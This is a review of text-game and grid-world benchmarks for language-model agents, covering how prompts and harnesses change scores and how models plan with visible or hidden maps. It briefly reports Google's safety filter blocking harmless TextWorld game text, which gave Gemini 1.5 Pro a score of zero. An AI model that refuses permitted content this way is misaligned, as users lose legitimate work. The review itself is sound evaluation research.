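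BALROG's harder games exposed failures of long-term planning, and newer models have only partly improved on them. In 2024, no model solved a single Boxoban puzzle, a MiniHack task in which the player pushes boulders onto marked places and can get one permanently stuck in a corner. Newer models complete many more MiniHack tasks, reaching 40.0% on the leaderboard, though the tasks they complete cannot be identified from that score alone. Progress on NetHack is still below 10%.

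Paglieri and colleagues also describe a "knowing-doing gap". Models playing NetHack often left the dungeon shortly after the start, which ends the game at once, or died from eating rotten food. When the researchers asked the same models about these actions in a separate conversation, the models correctly answered that they were fatal. This may be because a direct question points to the relevant fact, while in play the model has to recall it without a cue, among many other things that might matter.

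TALES shows a related gap in models of 2025 and early 2026. Leading models can recite solutions to many of the Jericho games from memory, but the earlier ones would start on a remembered sequence, lose their place at the first death, reset or unexpected event, and end up in loops. Cui and colleagues attribute the lead of the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, more to its recovery from such events than to better knowledge of the games. After a setback, it found its place in the sequence again and followed it to the end.

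## How prompts and test rules change the score

GPT-4o's TextWorld scores in TALES and BALROG differ mostly because the two benchmarks use different games. Even with the same model and games, a different harness can change the score. The harness determines what text the model gets before play, how much of the episode's history it gets at each step, and what happens when the game can't use its reply.

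### Hints in the prompt

Cui and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the ten TextWorld cooking games in TALES, using prompts that gave different amounts of help. One was their own minimal prompt. The others included the kinds of information that four earlier projects give their agents: BALROG, Intelligent Go-Explore, the benchmark AgentBoard, and verl-agent, a framework for training agents by reinforcement learning.

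| Prompt | Added information | TextWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| TALES | None | 18% |
| BALROG | Command formats and rules of the world | 28% |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | Command formats and rules of the world | 28% |
| AgentBoard | Command formats | 32% |
| verl-agent | Admissible actions at every step | 39% |

The score more than doubles from the first row to the last. Each game counts for ten points, so the 21-point gain equals about two complete games. The gap between 28% and 32% is less than half a game, too small to show that adding the rules of the world lowered the score.

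Cui and colleagues distinguish two kinds of help. Privileged information is knowledge the agent cannot get from inside the game, such as the list of admissible actions, which the engine computes from the full state. A player can type *open chest* and see whether it works, but that uses a step, and no command prints the whole list. Domain information is knowledge a player could discover by exploring, such as the rule that meals can only be prepared in the kitchen.

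Command formats are domain information, but an agent can get them by typing *help*, which the minimal prompt suggests doing when stuck. Qwen3-8B could therefore have used one of its 100 steps to get the information behind AgentBoard's 32%, but apparently it rarely did. If looking up the rules is part of the test, as Cui and colleagues think, the 14-point difference is a finding rather than a distortion.

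Besides command formats, BALROG's cooking prompt includes warnings about appliances and about cutting food before cooking it. A list of admissible actions has no such warnings, and it can include commands that ruin the meal, because the game accepts them. In tests by Deußer and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B chose from such a list and lost eight of the ten easy cooking games by cooking an ingredient that the recipe did not require it to cook.

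These comparisons used small or medium-sized models. Claude Opus 5 gets full marks on the same ten TALES games with the minimal prompt, so hints could not raise its score. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and harnesses interact, cites a benchmark in which weaker models were also more sensitive to the harness.

### Training with the hints

Hints can have a larger effect when the model also trains with them. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with the plain prompt, with the text of *help* added, and with the admissible actions added. They left out Jericho because it was too hard, and averaged three runs for each setting. The hints inflated success rates by up to 60%.

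The list of admissible actions helped most in ALFWorld and TextWorldExpress. It brought no similar gain in TextWorld, and performance fell in ScienceWorld, a suite of school science tasks. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the dead states in these last two worlds, because the list doesn't mark the commands that make a task impossible to finish. ScienceWorld also has so many objects that the list can fill the prompt with useless combinations. Training there averaged about 54 hours with the list and 22 hours without it.

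The *help* text improved results everywhere except in TextWorldExpress, where it only repeats the goal. Cui and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid training on privileged information because agents come to rely on it. Changing the list after training and seeing what the agent does would test that reliance more directly.

*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) tests six open models in ALFWorld, where agents can be given a list of available commands. When an agent stands at a fridge, the list includes a command for taking an apple only if the fridge holds one, so the agent can learn what is in the fridge without reading the description. According to the paper, a fixed search order and this one fact about each location are enough to solve ALFWorld. The trained agents used both the list and the description, followed what they read there, and mostly ignored reports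 that an action had failed. The paper also tests agents on a list with decoy commands, but some failures there may only reflect unfamiliarity, because agents never see decoys in training.

### When the model writes the game's replies

The harness also has to turn the model's reply into a command. TALES sends the reply to the game exactly as written, which caused trouble with Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6. These models often wrote a command followed by an invented game reply, another command, and sometimes an ending. They later treated the invented events as fact.

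Cui and colleagues examined 1,100 replies that Claude Opus 4.8 gave in Jericho games and found 478 of this kind, or 43%. On matched games, the model's average peak score was 38.9% with a tool for submitting commands and 5.3% without it. The drop reflects how the model ends its replies much more than how well it plays. (The matched games were probably easier than most, since the same model averages 17.3% over all 54 Jericho games with the tool.)

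The tool adds one sentence to the prompt, instructing the model to submit each command through a function called *submit_command*. Only the text inside the function call reaches the game. The tool marks where each command begins and ends, but doesn't suggest or correct commands.

To check whether the tool for submitting commands gives an unfair advantage, Cui and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, which does not need it. The model scored 17.8 on Jericho with the tool and 16.2 without it, with standard deviations between runs of 1.8 and 1.2, so any advantage is small. In the 500-step Jericho games, Claude Opus 5.5, which no longer needs the tool, played in plain text, while GPT-6 Astra used the tool. Given the Opus 4.6 result, this difference probably explains little of the gap between their scores.

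When a model gives an unusable reply, BALROG records it and carries out a default action, so the log shows how often the model failed to produce a valid command. The default action can still affect the result. Doing nothing uses up a step, and moving north may leave the model in a place it did not choose.

### A better explanation of BabyAI

In a short test on BabyAI-Text, Deußer and colleagues showed how much a model can gain from clearer instructions without writing out any reasoning. They tested Jev, which only picks from a list of options. Their standard prompt came from Carta and colleagues, who wrote it for agents that would learn the effects of actions during training. It names the six actions without explaining them. It also leaves out that an agent that walks into an object stays where it is, and that facing the object is enough to complete a *go to* mission.

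For the second run, Deußer and colleagues added BALROG's instructions, which state the goal, describe each action briefly and advise against repeating an action that changes nothing. The 250 missions were the same:

| Measure | Original prompt | With BALROG's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| 95% interval | 16.0–25.6% | 20.4–30.8% |
| Go to an object | 50% | 50% |
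| Pick up an object | 26% | 44% |
| Pick up, then go to | 18% | 28% |
| Open a door | 8% | 2% |
| Put one object next to another | 2% | 4% |
| Steps that left the view unchanged | 82% | 65% |
| Forward moves into an obstacle | 96% | 94% |

The intervals overlap, but comparing the results mission by mission is more sensitive. Jev completed 24 missions only with the instructions and 12 only without them. If the instructions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 6.5% of such experiments, so the gain is plausible but not established.

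With the advice, turns rose from 7% to 28% of Jev's actions, but nearly all its forward moves still ran into something. Deußer and colleagues conclude that the wording explains part of Jev's poor result, but not its failure to notice that an action had no effect. BALROG's text also doesn't quite fit BabyAI, because it describes *pick up* as taking the object below the agent, when the object has to be in front.

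The same researchers found a much larger effect in FrozenLake, where the player sees the whole map and may slip sideways on the ice. They asked Jev for the best move at 500 fixed positions. It chose well in 32.0% of them with the standard request, and in 37.0% when the request also explained that a safe move can lead away from the goal. When each option listed the tiles where the move could land and the probability of each, Jev chose well in 62.4%. That request does part of the planning for the model by working out each move's consequences one step ahead. A harness that adds such information improves the whole system, but may not improve the model's own ability to work out consequences.

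### Memory, images and blocked prompts in BALROG

Paglieri and colleagues chose a history of 16 observations to keep BALROG's tests consistent across games, and they let other teams change it. In an 80-step TextWorld game, the last prompt covers about a fifth of the episode. A model that returns to a room after 20 steps may no longer have a record of its first visit, so this limit could cause some of the aimless wandering in Coin Collector. The clockwise rule would still work with a history this short.

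Giving an agent a longer history does not guarantee better play. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev the full record of each ALFWorld and TextWorld game, but it still went back into dead ends listed in that record. In ALFWorld it once repeated an action 46 times in a row with the same result each time.

BALROG also tested models with images. The picture shows only the current state and comes in addition to the text description, while earlier steps remain in text to limit computing costs. The published averages for the two formats are not directly comparable, because TextWorld has no images and counts only in the text average. Leaving TextWorld out of both gives a fairer comparison:

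| Model | Text, all six games | Text, without TextWorld | Text and image, without TextWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 30.8 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 30.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 30.5 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.2 | 25.8 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B did clearly worse when images were added to the text. On BabyAI alone, GPT-4o's drop is 2.7 times its standard error and unlikely to be chance, while Claude's rise is only 1.6 times its standard error and could be chance.

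Paglieri and colleagues suspected that models might do better with more familiar images, so they redrew the survival game Crafter with three-dimensional Minecraft graphics. Scores did not improve, and Claude's fell from 37.3% to 25.5%.

Image tests in other worlds may use a different setup under the same name. ALFWorld can supply both a picture and a description at each step. *GTR-Turbo* (2025), a paper on training models that process images, removes the description so that the agent has to recognise objects from the picture. This makes the task harder, and the scores are not comparable with those from the text game.

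Gemini 1.5 Pro's apparent gain from images, from 21.0 to 25.8, comes almost entirely from its zero on TextWorld, where Google's safety filter blocked the harmless game text. The blocked requests were a real failure for someone choosing a service to run an agent on, but a test of whether Gemini can find its way through a maze should treat the result as missing rather than zero.

### Minimal or realistic harnesses

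Cui and colleagues argue for a minimal harness because it comes closest to measuring the model itself. Hints can raise weak models' scores nearly to those of strong ones and so hide real differences. A common baseline also lets researchers measure what an addition contributes. If an agent with elaborate memory tools solved the Jericho games, for example, the useful measure would be how much it outscored the same model without the tools.

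A minimal harness still involves choices. TALES limits replies to a short phrase, suggests *help* and passes the model's text to the game unedited. Cui and colleagues made an exception to that last rule for Claude Opus 4.8, which would otherwise have looked like a very poor player.

The case for a richer harness is that people use models inside working systems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that every score depends on both the model and the harness. It cites Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the tasks in a software-repair benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Deußer and colleagues likewise suggest having the harness record visited places and useless actions when a model like Jev makes the choices.

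A richer harness can raise or lower the score. *ACCORD* (2026) compares three ways of running GPT-5-mini on the same 109 ALFWorld games. With ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, the model won 77 games (70.6%). Adding a second model to summarise the state of the world raised this to 85 (78.0%). Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers, lowered it to 68 (62.4%). *Finding the Right Fit* offers a possible explanation from other agent tasks. In those tasks, corrections worked when the harness returned a usable signal, but models that checked their work against their own criteria often missed errors.

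Evidence from programming suggests that harness effects can also be small. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the task 32%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no harness that was consistently best, because the direction of the effect changed with the model. It also points out that few studies check whether switching harnesses changes a score more than rerunning the same one. Game prompts may matter more than coding harnesses because they can supply facts that the player is supposed to find out.

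Researchers can report results with and without help such as a list of admissible actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) does this in ALFWorld, testing its agents once with the list and once with only a description of the command format.

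## Experiments that show the agent the whole grid

An agent that fails a BabyAI mission may have searched badly, forgotten a room, misunderstood an action, or made a poor plan from facts it already had. The success rate does not distinguish these causes. Researchers can rule out bad searching by giving the agent the complete map at the start. In the three-box game, this means telling the agent which box holds the key. Its belief state then assigns all the probability to the true state, so opening more than one box is a mistake.

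*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents that cross a fully visible grid one move at a time. Because the agent can see the true state, a standard algorithm can compute the best move from every square, so the researchers can judge each choice exactly.

The agent also needs the rules, since seeing a switch on the map doesn't help if it doesn't know what the switch does. If the prompt states the map, the rules and the goal, poor exploration and unseen facts can't explain a failure. The agent can still fail by misreading the prompt or losing track of a long calculation, as well as by planning badly.

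### BabyAI as a list of coordinates

*LLM-BabyBench*, by Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, applies this idea to BabyAI. In the October 2026 version, the prompt describes the six actions and their effects, then lists the size of the grid, the agent's position and direction, and the coordinates of every object. In one 8×8 sample grid, the agent stands at (5, 3) facing south and must go to a red ball at (5, 1). There is also a grey ball at (3, 3). Rows are numbered from the top, so the red ball is behind the agent. The actions *left*, *left*, *forward* take the agent to (5, 2), facing the red ball.

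The model answers once, and a program extracts the answer and checks it in the simulator. The reference solver, OmniBot, is a version of BabyAI's expert bot that sees every object from the start. It solves every mission in the benchmark, partly because the team left out three of BabyAI's 19 levels: Unlock, PutNext and GoToImpUnlock. These levels can produce impossible missions, for example when the only green key lies behind the locked green door. If the 2018 levels had the same flaw, it may explain some of the trained networks' failures on GoToImpUnlock.

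The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Predict** gives the model a sequence of actions and asks where the agent ends up and which way it faces.
- **Plan** asks for a sequence of actions that takes the agent to a red ball. It uses specially built single rooms, from 8×8 to 32×32 tiles, with 4 to 180 other objects in the way.
- **Decompose** gives the model a full BabyAI mission and asks for a list of subgoals, such as going next to a door and opening it.

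Each model made three attempts at each of 320 instances per task. Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-72B don't reason at length before answering, but Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can. Malek and colleagues left these four models' reasoning controls at the default settings, which differ widely. GPT-5.4's default reasoning effort is "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. The Claude models probably also ran without extended thinking, since it is off unless the request turns it on. Kimi, by contrast, took about four to five minutes per answer on average, compared with 4 to 8 seconds for GPT-5.4 and 12 to 25 seconds for the Claude models.

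### Simulating and planning

The table gives single-attempt success rates in per cent. The last five columns group the Plan instances by the length of the OmniBot's solution.

| Model | Predict | Plan, all | L50 | ≤10 actions | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–30 | 31+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.0 | 74.9 | 30 | 88.2 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 59.6 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 25 | 99.7 | 92.9 | 76.9 | 48.1 | 22.2 |
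| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 23 | 98.3 | 84.5 | 58.5 | 45.4 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 31.6 | 9 | 61.4 | 19.6 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 16.8 | under 7 | 38.8 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 | 5.1 | under 7 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.9 | 6.9 | under 7 | 17.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Malek and colleagues modelled the planning horizon, L50 (the length at which single-attempt success falls to 50%), on a similar measure in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They assign each group of instances a representative length and draw straight lines between the points. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, succeeds 76.9% of the time at 18 actions and 48.1% at 25.5. The line between these points crosses 50% at

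$$18 + \frac{76.9 - 50}{76.9 - 48.1} \times 7.5 \approx 25$$

A model with an L50 of 25 would have a different L50 on a different mix of grids. With 120 other objects in the room, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 48.3% of the time on 24×24 grids and 80.0% on 32×32 grids. The larger grid is less crowded, so more direct routes are open.

A constant error rate per action cannot explain the curve for Claude Opus 4.6. To fit the compounding formula, the rate would have to rise from about 0.04% per action in the shortest group to 4% in the longest. Repeated attempts also suggest that the failures are systematic. If each attempt failed independently 22.8% of the time, at least one of three would succeed on 98.8% of the grids, but the model did so on only 85.9%.

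Malek and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can simulate longer action sequences in this world than they can plan. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the final state for 77% of sequences of 26 or more actions, but it found a valid plan for only 22.2% of the grids that need more than 30 actions. But the two tasks differ in more than the need to plan. In Predict, a model can trace a sequence that never meets an obstacle by counting moves and turns, without using a map. Predict also uses ordinary BabyAI levels with at most 20 objects, while the largest Plan grids hold up to 180. A good Predict score therefore doesn't establish that a model could spot a collision in its own plan on such a grid. On the 32×32 grids, 95% of Claude Opus 4.6's failed plans contained at least one collision.

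### The corridor habit

Malek and colleagues found a recurring procedure in the working that the two Claude models write out. The model calculates how far away the target is in each direction and proposes an L-shaped route along one row and one column. It then checks the object list for anything in the way. If it finds something, it shifts the route by a row or a column and checks again, accepting the first route that looks clear.

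A clear corridor is close to the best possible route, because it only moves towards the target and has few turns. But when objects obstruct all the corridors, the procedure has nothing else to offer, even though a longer route may exist. This small grid is an example, with A for the agent (facing right), B for the ball and # for a wall:

```
A . . . .
# # # # .
. . . . .
. # # # #
. . . . B
```

The agent cannot start by moving down. If it goes right along the top row and then down the last column, it hits the wall in the fourth row, and if it goes down a middle column instead, it is blocked at the second row. The only path goes right along the top, down two rows, back to the left edge, down again, and right to the ball, so a model that considers only moves to the right and down will never find it.

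Breadth-first search finds it without any insight into the layout. It marks every tile one step from the start, then every unmarked tile one step from those, and so on until it is next to the ball:

```
 0  1  2  3  4
 #  #  #  #  5
10  9  8  7  6
11  #  #  #  #
12 13 14 15  B
```

The search marks 16 tiles and finds a route of 15 moves. With four turns, the agent needs 19 actions, compared with 8 if there were no walls, so the detour is 11 actions. To count turns exactly, the search has to treat each direction the agent can face as a separate state. Even a 32×32 grid has only 900 tiles inside its walls, which makes 3,600 states, a trivial number for a computer. Breadth-first search would solve every grid in the Plan task. (The obstacles there are objects that an agent could also pick up, which is why the example has walls.)

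The benchmark's results fit this account fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99% of the grids with a detour of at most three actions, 69% with four to eight, 17% with nine to sixteen and 5% with longer detours. Its successful plans were nearly as efficient on large grids as on small ones. On average, the OmniBot's solutions were 93% as long as the model's on the 32×32 grids and 96% as long on the 8×8 grids.

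Stable efficiency can't separate the corridor habit from an unfinished search. Malek and colleagues argue that a model searching under a fixed budget would degrade gradually, returning valid but longer routes as grids grow. But a breadth-first search that ran out of budget would return nothing, and every route it did return would be as short as possible. The model's written reasoning is better evidence. On the largest grids, Claude Opus 4.6's failed responses are longer than its successful ones and mention obstacles more often, but they keep no record of the routes already ruled out. In one of them, the model tried three rows, went back to the first, and settled on a route without checking its last part.

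This evidence is still thin. The team read one response in full and used a model to help check others, and Kimi and GPT-5.4 show too little of their reasoning for the same analysis. The corridor habit also can't explain the 69% success rate with moderate detours unless it includes several shifts. Malek and colleagues propose, but have not run, a test of whether the missing record is the problem. If it is, supplying a record should help, while asking the model to check more carefully should not.

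### Subgoals that leave out the doors

In Decompose, the OmniBot carries out the model's list of subgoals and can add its own when something is in the way. Malek and colleagues compute one success rate that allows any number of additions and another that allows none. The models' lists succeeded on 76% to 89% of missions when additions were allowed and on 36% to 72% when they were not, with Kimi scoring highest on the second measure. On the 19 missions that require ten or more subgoals, the success rate with additions was 53% to 72%, but none of the 399 attempts succeeded without them.

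The lists mostly omit steps that the mission sentence doesn't mention. One mission was to open a red door, go to the blue door and then pick up a green key. GPT-5.4 wrote five subgoals and opened only the red door, although the route led through three more doors. The OmniBot had to add eleven subgoals. Over all 399 attempts on the long missions, the models supplied 23% of the door openings they needed.

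The test without help is stricter than it may seem. After a mission that involves picking something up, the OmniBot always adds a subgoal for putting the object down, and the prompt doesn't explain this convention. Like the original bot, the OmniBot also adds subgoals as it meets obstacles instead of writing a complete plan in advance. On the 177 missions where it never adds to its opening plan, every model's unaided success rate was between 64% and 88%. On the 69 where it adds three or more subgoals, six models were at 12% or below and Kimi was at 44%.

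The prompt described the whole grid but still contained one ambiguity. It asked for the coordinates that the agent should "go next to", meaning the object's own coordinates, but Claude Opus 4.6 often gave the neighbouring tile instead, which left the agent one tile short. On missions to open a door, it did this in 55% of attempts. It succeeded in 6% of those attempts, compared with 93% when it gave the door's own position.

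### Are the scores an upper bound?

Malek and colleagues call their scores an upper bound on how well the same models would plan in realistic settings, where an agent must also see, remember and interpret. They limit the claim to models queried in the same way and exclude gains from more computation. The claim is reasonable with those limits. But in BabyAI and TextWorld an agent usually chooses one action, sees the result and chooses again, while in the Plan task a model must choose the whole route before seeing any results.

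On a 32×32 grid with 160 other objects, Kimi K2.5 wrote a 23-action plan for a task that the OmniBot needed 20 actions to complete. The first twelve actions worked. The thirteenth ran into a grey ball whose coordinates were in the prompt, and the next eight repeated the same move. The plan left the agent eight tiles from the target. An agent acting step by step could have tried to go around the ball after one wasted action.

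*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) directly compares acting step by step with planning ahead. It introduces MultiNet v2.0, a set of mazes based on MiniGrid, the simulator underneath BabyAI. In a preliminary test, three models tried 15 mazes each, using an image of the whole maze and a text description of the current state. Together they solved 27 of 45 when they chose one action per turn, 20 when they planned several steps at a time, and 11 when they wrote out the full sequence at once. The gap between 27 and 11 is too large to be chance, but the gap between 27 and 20 could be. The prompt did not explain how keys and switches work, so acting step by step might have helped the models learn the rules. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the models solved 25 mazes instead of 27 when the prompt did explain them.

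A model can also use feedback to repair a plan written in advance. In an example from TextWorld, *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) describes a model that planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. A checking program returned the position of the error and a list of admissible actions, and the model's next plan reached the goal. The list probably helped a lot, since it contained the exact command for taking the spork.

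So agents that act step by step can score higher than the Plan results, but they won't necessarily, because an agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. In the main MultiNet test, the models saw only images, and no text told them whether an action had worked. Of the last 30 actions before Claude Opus 4.8 failed, 91% were moves into a wall. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail, suggests a possible cause in the harness. Most agent programs copy the failed action word for word into the next prompt, followed by the error message, so the model continues from text that contains the action it should avoid.

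### Longer reasoning and newer models

Malek and colleagues leave extended reasoning on the Plan task to future work, and they tested no models newer than spring 2026. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested reasoning on a related task in *From Pixels to BFS*, asking models for the complete shortest route through each of 100 mazes of up to 13×13 tiles, shown as images. GPT-5.4 solved 12 without reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium effort. GPT-5.4's L50 of 9 in LLM-BabyBench, measured at its default of no reasoning, is therefore probably a poor guide to how far it can plan when it reasons.

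Some of the mazes had no route, and a model can only be sure of that after ruling out every possible one. GPT-5.4 correctly identified 1 of 14 such mazes without reasoning and 13 at medium effort. Where the reasoning is visible, it consists of copying the maze into a text grid, trying a path, backing up at a wall and trying another. Rodríguez Salgado regards this as brute force and as evidence against human-like spatial understanding. The corridor procedure lacks this kind of search.

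The Claude models had trouble reading the images, so Rodríguez Salgado also gave them the mazes as text. At low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 of the 100 mazes and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90. He did not run the text version without reasoning, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the success is due to reasoning.

Longer routes remained difficult. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 mazes at medium effort but only 4 of 10 on 20×20 grids, and three of those four had no route. It solved one of the seven that did have a route, where the shortest routes were 28 to 42 moves long. Of the other six, it ran out of its 8,192 output tokens on two, wrongly declared one impossible, and gave the right length but a wrong route on three. A larger token limit would not necessarily fix the last four failures. *SokoBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on fully stated puzzles based on the box-pushing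 game Sokoban. Reasoning models were fairly accurate on short corridors but failed completely on long ones, often because they repeated the same action or thought until they reached the token limit.

The strongest reasoning models do better on other planning tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created planning tasks, against 234 for the best classical planning program. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models clearly outperformed a standard planning program on complex block-stacking problems with several goals. All of these tasks state every fact in the prompt, as LLM-BabyBench does, so the short planning horizons seen in LLM-BabyBench are not a general property of language models.

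GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also played 50 MultiNet mazes, choosing one action at a time from images. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, including some whose best route takes 77 to 89 actions. Route length explained less than 2% of the variation in how far either model got. Neither solved any of the 35 mazes that contain a switch and a gate. The agent has to stand on the switch and toggle it, which the prompt doesn't explain, and GPT-6 Astra tried 63 times to pick the switch up instead. Claude Opus 5.5 tried 570 times to pick up a key from the neighbouring tile, which works in standard MiniGrid but not in these mazes, where the agent has to stand on the key. These failures come from rules that the prompt left out, so they don't show how far the two models can plan on a grid whose rules they know.

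## Experiments that hide the map

A model that plans well on a visible grid may do badly when it has to discover the layout for itself. The most direct test is to give a model the same problems with and without the map. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 Coin Collector problems of nine rooms each. The full description lists every connection, such as room 9 being west of room 4. The partial description gives only the names of the rooms, the agent's starting room and the room with the coin. The agent knows where the coin is but not how to get there, whereas in the original Coin Collector it knows neither.

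### Waiting for facts or guessing them

Huang and colleagues compare two strategies. A "conservative" agent relies only on facts it has read or observed. These facts rarely give it a full route to the coin, so it plans towards a nearer goal, such as entering an unexplored room, and extends the plan when that works. An "aggressive" agent guesses the missing connections and plans all the way to the coin. It replans only when the game rejects a move, starting from the room it has reached.

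Each strategy comes in two forms. In the direct form, the language model writes the actions itself. In the other form, it describes the problem in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and a classical planning program works out the actions. A PDDL description has two files:

- The domain file defines the actions. Moving between two rooms, for example, requires the agent to be in the first room and the rooms to be connected, and it changes the agent's location.
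- The problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal.

The planning program searches for a sequence of actions from the starting facts to the goal. Standard PDDL treats every fact missing from the file as false, so the program can't use a connection that the agent hasn't seen. A cautious PDDL writer therefore has to set a goal reachable through known connections, while one that makes assumptions adds its guesses to the file as if it had seen them.

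Room numbers give no clue to the layout, so Huang and colleagues selected problems in which some connections were very common and others rare. They gave the assuming agents ten statistics about these connections, such as that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of cases, and also ran those agents without the statistics. The cautious agents never received the statistics, because Huang and colleagues regard even choosing an exit by its probability as a form of assumption.

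An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or the game rejects an action. Agents with the map had one attempt. Agents without it had between 9 and 12, one more than the number of hidden connections, which is the most that a logical player could need. These are the results without the map, averaged over Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B:

| Agent | Success rate | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
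|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, cautious | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Direct, assuming, no statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Direct, assuming, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| PDDL, cautious | 92% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| PDDL, assuming, no statistics | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| PDDL, assuming, with statistics | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Hiding the map barely affected the success rate of the direct planners, which had solved 98% to 100% of the problems with the map. The shortest route to the coin is two or three moves in 72 of the 100 problems and never more than six. A simple program that always walks to the nearest unvisited room solved all 100, taking 7.2 actions on average, compared with 4.1 for a program with the map.

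The success rates with and without the map are hard to compare because the number of attempts also changes. DeepSeek-Flash, as a cautious PDDL writer, solved 69% of the problems with the map and 99% without it. It often left the agent's original room in the PDDL file after the agent had moved. That mistake ended the run when only one attempt was allowed, but otherwise only used up an attempt.

The clearest effect is on the number of model calls. Huang and colleagues report that assuming agents with statistics needed around 40% fewer calls than cautious agents. In the table, direct planners that assumed and had statistics needed 42% fewer, but most of that reduction depends on the statistics. Without them, assuming agents needed only 13% fewer calls than cautious agents, and adding the statistics cut the remaining calls by a third. A cautious agent that used the statistics to decide which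 exit to try first might also need fewer calls, but Huang and colleagues did not test one.

A failed attempt in this game only uses up another call, which favours guessing. In a cooking game, using the wrong appliance can ruin the meal and could lose the whole episode. Huang and colleagues recommend caution when mistakes are serious or when the agent has little to base its guesses on. They also tested a mixture that starts by assuming and becomes cautious after a set number of failures. With statistics, the direct version averaged 1.1 failed attempts and 2.9 calls, about a third fewer failures than the assuming agent with 0.3 more calls.

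### Probabilities written down as facts

To see how the models used the statistics, Huang and colleagues examined the problem files from the PDDL writers that make assumptions. They counted the connections in these files that appeared in the statistics but that the agent had not observed. The models relied much more on connections with a high stated probability, from which Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treat such statistics almost as facts.

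This is partly because a standard PDDL file can't express an 86% chance, so a model has to write a likely connection as certain in order to use it. Planning on the most likely map is also reasonable when a wrong guess wastes only one call. But the risk grows with each uncertain connection in a route. A plan that relies on three independent connections with probabilities of 86%, 84% and 83% works only 60% of the time.

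The stronger evidence of over-reliance comes from cases where the agent had already learned the truth. Gemini-3-Flash made 0.79 failed moves per problem that contradicted known facts when it had the statistics, compared with 0.47 when it did not. In some of these cases, it observed that a likely connection did not exist and later put that connection back into the file. In a correct belief state, that observation sets the connection's probability to zero, however high it was before.

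Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the same 100 problems, so they were all accurate. The statistics reduced failures caused by wrong guesses by 42% to 46%, depending on the model. How much a misleading statistic would hurt is unknown.

### Common sense instead of statistics

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison in a household game based on ALFWorld. It has five rooms, each with three places, such as a cabinet or a bed, that hold one object each. The agent has to carry a named object to a place in another room. The description names all the rooms, places and objects but leaves out how the rooms connect and where everything is. The agents get no statistics, because the rooms have realistic contents and a model can use ordinary knowledge, for example by looking for slippers on the shoe rack.

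As direct planners, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B solved 98% to 100% of these 100 problems with either strategy. The agents that made assumptions used 3.8 and 3.7 calls per problem, at least a third fewer than the 5.7 and 5.9 the cautious agents used. In Coin Collector, assuming without statistics saved only 13%, so the models' common sense probably helped. A version with objects in unlikely places would test this directly, but the study doesn't include one.

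The PDDL writers did much worse here, with success rates from 26% to 75%. The two strategies differed by at most 12 points within each model. The direct planners solved nearly everything with the same facts hidden, so most of the loss comes from having to describe the household correctly in PDDL rather than from the hidden information.

### Exploring through a 5×5 window

In Huang and colleagues' games, an agent discovers the map one room at a time. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026), it discovers the map tile by tile. The models receive a 19×21 grid as text, with question marks for unknown tiles, and choose one of four directions each turn. Every move reveals the 5×5 square of tiles around the agent. In the navigation task, the agent knows the position of the goal and has 400 moves to reach it. In the exploration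 task, it has to reveal as much of the grid as possible.

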